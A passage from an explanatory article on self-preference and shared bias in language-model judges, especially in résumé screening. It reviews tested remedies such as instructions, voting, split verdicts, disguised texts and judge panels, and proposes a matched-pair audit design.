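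There were exceptions. When both passages were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own about 63% of the time on one set of questions. It also favoured passages that a model had written specifically to answer the question, choosing them 86% of the time in one collection and 75% in the other. This may explain why Tan, Sun and colleagues found that models followed their own wrong passages about 80% of the time. The models in that study had written their passages to answer the question instead of paraphrasing a human text.

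### Errors that average out and errors that judges share

A family preference shrinks when judges from several families vote, because each favours a different system. A preference that all judges share does not. Suppose people also enter the invented benchmark and deserve 63 points, one more than A's system, and every judge adds 5 points to any model's text. A's system now averages 68.3 and the people still get 63. With one judge from each of n families, the average error in favour of a model's text is:

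shared lift + family lift / n

With three families this is 5 + 4/3 = 6.3 points, and with twenty it is still 5.2. All the judges would rank A's system above the people, and readers could easily mistake that agreement for proof that the system is better. The shared lift still cancels out when the judges compare only models.

Search engines that write answers from web pages offer some evidence of how similar models' preferences are. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared pages that an engine used heavily with pages it used little, and had language models turn the differences into rules. The rules differed considerably between subject areas, and the engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude each had some rules of their own. Pages rewritten to follow an engine's own rules were also more prominent in its answers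 than pages rewritten to follow the same rules for every engine.

The engines' preferences are therefore not identical, and a page that one engine wrongly ignores may do better with another. But the rules don't concern who wrote a page, so they can't show whether the engines share a preference for model-written text.

Comparing model judges with each other can't reveal a bias they all share. Detecting such a bias requires a standard that doesn't come from a model, such as human verdicts or checkable facts.

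## Which remedies have been tested, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tried telling judges to ignore authorship, outvoting them with other models, splitting the verdict into parts and disguising the texts. Most of these lowered the measured bias in at least some judges. But a judge that chooses at random also has no bias, so a remedy is useful only if the judge can still tell a better text from a worse one. The one study that tested remedies on job applications didn't report whether its judges could still tell better applications from worse ones.

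### Telling the judge to ignore authorship

Xu and colleagues added two sentences to the judge's instructions, telling it to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumés. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions and had two small models vote alongside the judge. The table shows the gap between how often a judge picked its own summary and how often it picked the applicant's, after controls for text features.

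| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The paper concludes that both remedies cut the bias by more than half, but the instruction did so only for Llama. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still picked their own summary about 80 times in 100, a gap of about 60%.

It isn't clear why the instruction works. If a judge prefers a style without identifying the author, telling it to disregard authorship doesn't address the cause of that preference. Llama may have become fairer, or it may have become less confident in its choices in general. Still, the instruction is easy to add, so an employer might as well try it and measure the result.

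### Outvoting the judge

The two extra voters were Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which Xu and colleagues chose because both models showed little preference for their own text. A majority of the three votes decided each pair.

Suppose the small models just flip coins. The large judge then gets its way unless both coins go against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If it picks its own summary 91% of the time, that summary wins this share of the votes:

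0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.705

The gap falls from 82% to 41%. Two coins halve a gap of any size, so an employer could get the same result for free by flipping one coin to decide half of the verdicts.

The real votes cut the gaps by more than half, but the statistical controls may explain the extra reduction. Coin-flip votes act on the judge's actual choices, where GPT-4o's gap was 97.6%, and two of them would halve it to 48.8%. In this study, the controls changed the odds of a judge picking its own summary to roughly their square root. If they had the same effect after the vote, two coin-flip votes would produce the adjusted gaps in the last column.

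| Judge | Reported gap after the vote | Half the adjusted gap | Two coins, then the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 39% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 36% | 25% |

On this estimate, coin flips could account for the whole improvement. They would also make the verdicts less accurate. If a judge picks the better of two candidates 90% of the time, a majority vote combining its verdict with two coin flips would pick the better one only 70% of the time.

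### Splitting the verdict into parts

Yang and colleagues checked whether their judges were guessing. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

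They measure self-preference as the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the judge picks a designated answer both times when other models wrote both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, at 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points. The other 18 judges scored in between, three of them close to zero.

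The baseline mostly reflects how consistent a judge is, because a judge has no obvious reason to prefer either answer in those pairs. It doesn't show whether other judges like LongCat's answers as much as LongCat does. Some of the 30.7 points could therefore come from a popular style that the two scoring models didn't reward.

To identify judges that were guessing, the researchers gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Llama 3.2 3B had looked like the fairest judge, with a self-preference of −0.1 points, but it picked the clearly better answer only 51 times. On near-equal pairs of other models' answers, it chose the same answer in both orders less than 2% of the time, so nearly all its verdicts followed position. The same model is one of the two small voters in the résumé experiment. That experiment used a different task, but it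 showed each pair once, in random order, so if the model also followed position there, its votes were effectively random.

Yang and colleagues propose replacing the judge's overall verdict with five narrower ones. The judge picks the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the majority decides. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than the answer to a specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

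The paper tested this remedy on four judges with strong self-preference and reports an average reduction in bias of 31.5%. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points. The other three judges improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the paper calculated the overall figure. Asking judges to reason before answering did not reliably help.

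According to the paper, the four judges still recognised clearly better answers about as often as before. This is stronger evidence than the résumé study offers that a remedy can reduce bias without just adding noise, though it applies mainly to one judge. A test with clearly better answers can't show whether a judge has become worse at close calls, which decide who makes a shortlist. The method also takes more computation, because the judge makes five choices for every verdict.

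### Disguising the texts

Mahbub and Feng tried to stop judges from recognising their own text by having another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms before the judge compared it with another answer. The judges read stories and articles averaging about 4,200 words, and the answers were to a multiple-choice question. Each answer came with a short reason, and only one answer was right.

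The table shows how often four of the judges picked the right answer when their own was wrong.

| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The improvement was small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. With the synonyms, accuracy across all pairs, including those in which the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of nine judges and fell most for DeepSeek-V3, by 2.8 points. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons and found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

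Some of the gains may not come from reducing self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading test with their own control, only one of the three judges, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B did not, yet its overall accuracy had improved the most with the synonyms, by 5.35 points. The researchers warn that remedies may be correcting noise instead of self-preference.

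Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to shrink further, but it grew. Their explanation is that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which is its own.

Another test attached the judge's own reasoning to the competitor's correct answer, and the competitor's reasoning to the judge's wrong answer. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer. Style and agreement therefore both affect the judge's choice, and removing the influence of one leaves that of the other.

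Judging a career summary doesn't require a model to decide on a right answer, so paraphrasing might work better in hiring than it did in Mahbub and Feng's tests. But an employer doesn't know which applications the judge's model wrote, so it would have to reword all of them, and Mahbub and Feng didn't test changing both texts in a pair. Rewording can also add or lose facts, and applicants may reasonably object to a model rewriting what they said about themselves.

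### Panels of strong judges

Mahbub and Feng also recommend a majority vote, but only among judges that give firm verdicts, and without any model whose own text is being judged. Excluding those models is easy in a benchmark, where the source of each text is known, but an employer would have to guess which models applicants had used.

Even a panel from several developers can't cancel a taste that all its judges share, and voting can make that taste stronger. Suppose three judges each pick the model-written product description 78% of the time, which was the average in Laurito and colleagues' data. If their verdicts are independent, the majority picks it more often:

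0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 = 0.88

If the judges always agree, the rate stays at 78%.

Judges from different companies are also less independent than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The right label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

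k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the main test *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel was right 72.0% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

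The panel barely beat its best member in that test (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse than its best member in two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of panels had compared them with the average judge, which they do beat. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because the right answers were known. An employer usually doesn't know them, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad judge.

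The experiment shows that judges from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It doesn't measure a shared preference for model text, because the sentences had nothing to do with authorship.

### What employers can do

Pagan and colleagues advise keeping the model that helps people write separate from the model that screens them. A job site that offers both services could use models from different developers. This would limit self-preference but not AI–AI bias, and applicants could still use any chatbot they like.

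They also suggest choosing a judge whose rankings of full applications depend little on the writer model. Their measure gives tied letters the same rank, so a judge that gave every letter the same score would look perfectly neutral. An employer should therefore check that a seemingly neutral judge can also tell strong candidates from weak ones.

A more direct remedy is not to show the judge any prose. The employer could ask for jobs, dates and qualifications in a form, verify the ones that matter, and score those against the requirements. Nobody seems to have tested this against AI–AI bias, though in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues the writer model mattered less once judges could see the CV. The employer would need to score only the facts, because verifying them and then scoring the prose anyway would leave the preference for a style in place.

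If a model extracts the facts from ordinary résumés, the employer should test it on human-written and model-written résumés describing the same career and check that it extracts the same facts from both. This approach is less suitable for jobs such as copywriting, where the employer needs to see the applicant's writing.

### A matched-pair test

Xu and colleagues call for outside audits of hiring systems that include tests for self-preference, and Pagan and colleagues recommend repeating such audits as models change. The following design would measure AI–AI bias, same-family preference and self-preference together.

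1. Reduce 100 careers to fact sheets. For each one, have a person write a summary without AI, and have eight models write one each from the same facts and to the same length. Use two models from each of four developers.
2. Correct typing errors in all the summaries and remove any claim that isn't on the fact sheet.
3. Have several recruiters, who don't know who wrote what, compare each model's summary with the human one. Let them say that they have no preference.
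4. Have all eight models judge the same pairs in both orders, with a job description, and record which position each judge chose. This gives 64 combinations of judge and writer with 200 choices each, or 12,800 choices.
5. Compare the judges' overall preference for model text with the recruiters' to measure AI–AI bias. Then compare each judge's treatment of its own text, and of its sibling's, with what the averages for that judge and that writer predict.

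Żatuchin calculates that eight models should be enough to detect a five-point own-model premium. The table shows the chance of detecting this premium in designs of different sizes.

| Models | 200 choices per combination | 1,000 choices per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 81% |
| 8 | 86% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 98% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that results vary as much between combinations as they did for models from 2023 and 2024. With two models per developer, the same grid can estimate same-family preference almost as precisely as self-preference.

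Recording the order also helps to identify judges influenced by position. Awuni and colleagues point out that if a judge picks one text with probability *p* whatever the order, its verdict will flip with probability 2p(1 − p) when the order is swapped. This can't exceed 50%, so a judge that flips more often must be partly influenced by position. Their Gemma judge flipped on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that chose the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

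They also recommend recording how predictable each text is to the judge, where the model allows it. In their data, including predictability in the regression reduced the estimated same-family preference by 61%. This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

An employer can check a single screening tool without eight judges by running it, with its real instructions and full applications, on summaries written by people and by a few popular chatbots. For 80% power, the employer would need about 800 candidates to detect a shift from 50% to 55%, or about 200 to detect a shift to 60%, counting a pair shown in both orders as one candidate.

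Either version should also include pairs in which one candidate is better, for example because they have an extra qualification the job requires. The better candidate should have the human-written summary in half of these pairs and the model-written one in the other half. Suppose a judge picks the better candidate 95% of the time when that person has the model-written summary and 75% of the time when they have the human-written one. Its overall accuracy is 85%, and the gap between the two rates is 20 points. Adding two voters that choose at random would change the rates to 72.5% and 62.5%, which halves the gap but cuts accuracy to 67.5%. A remedy that works would bring both rates close to 85%.
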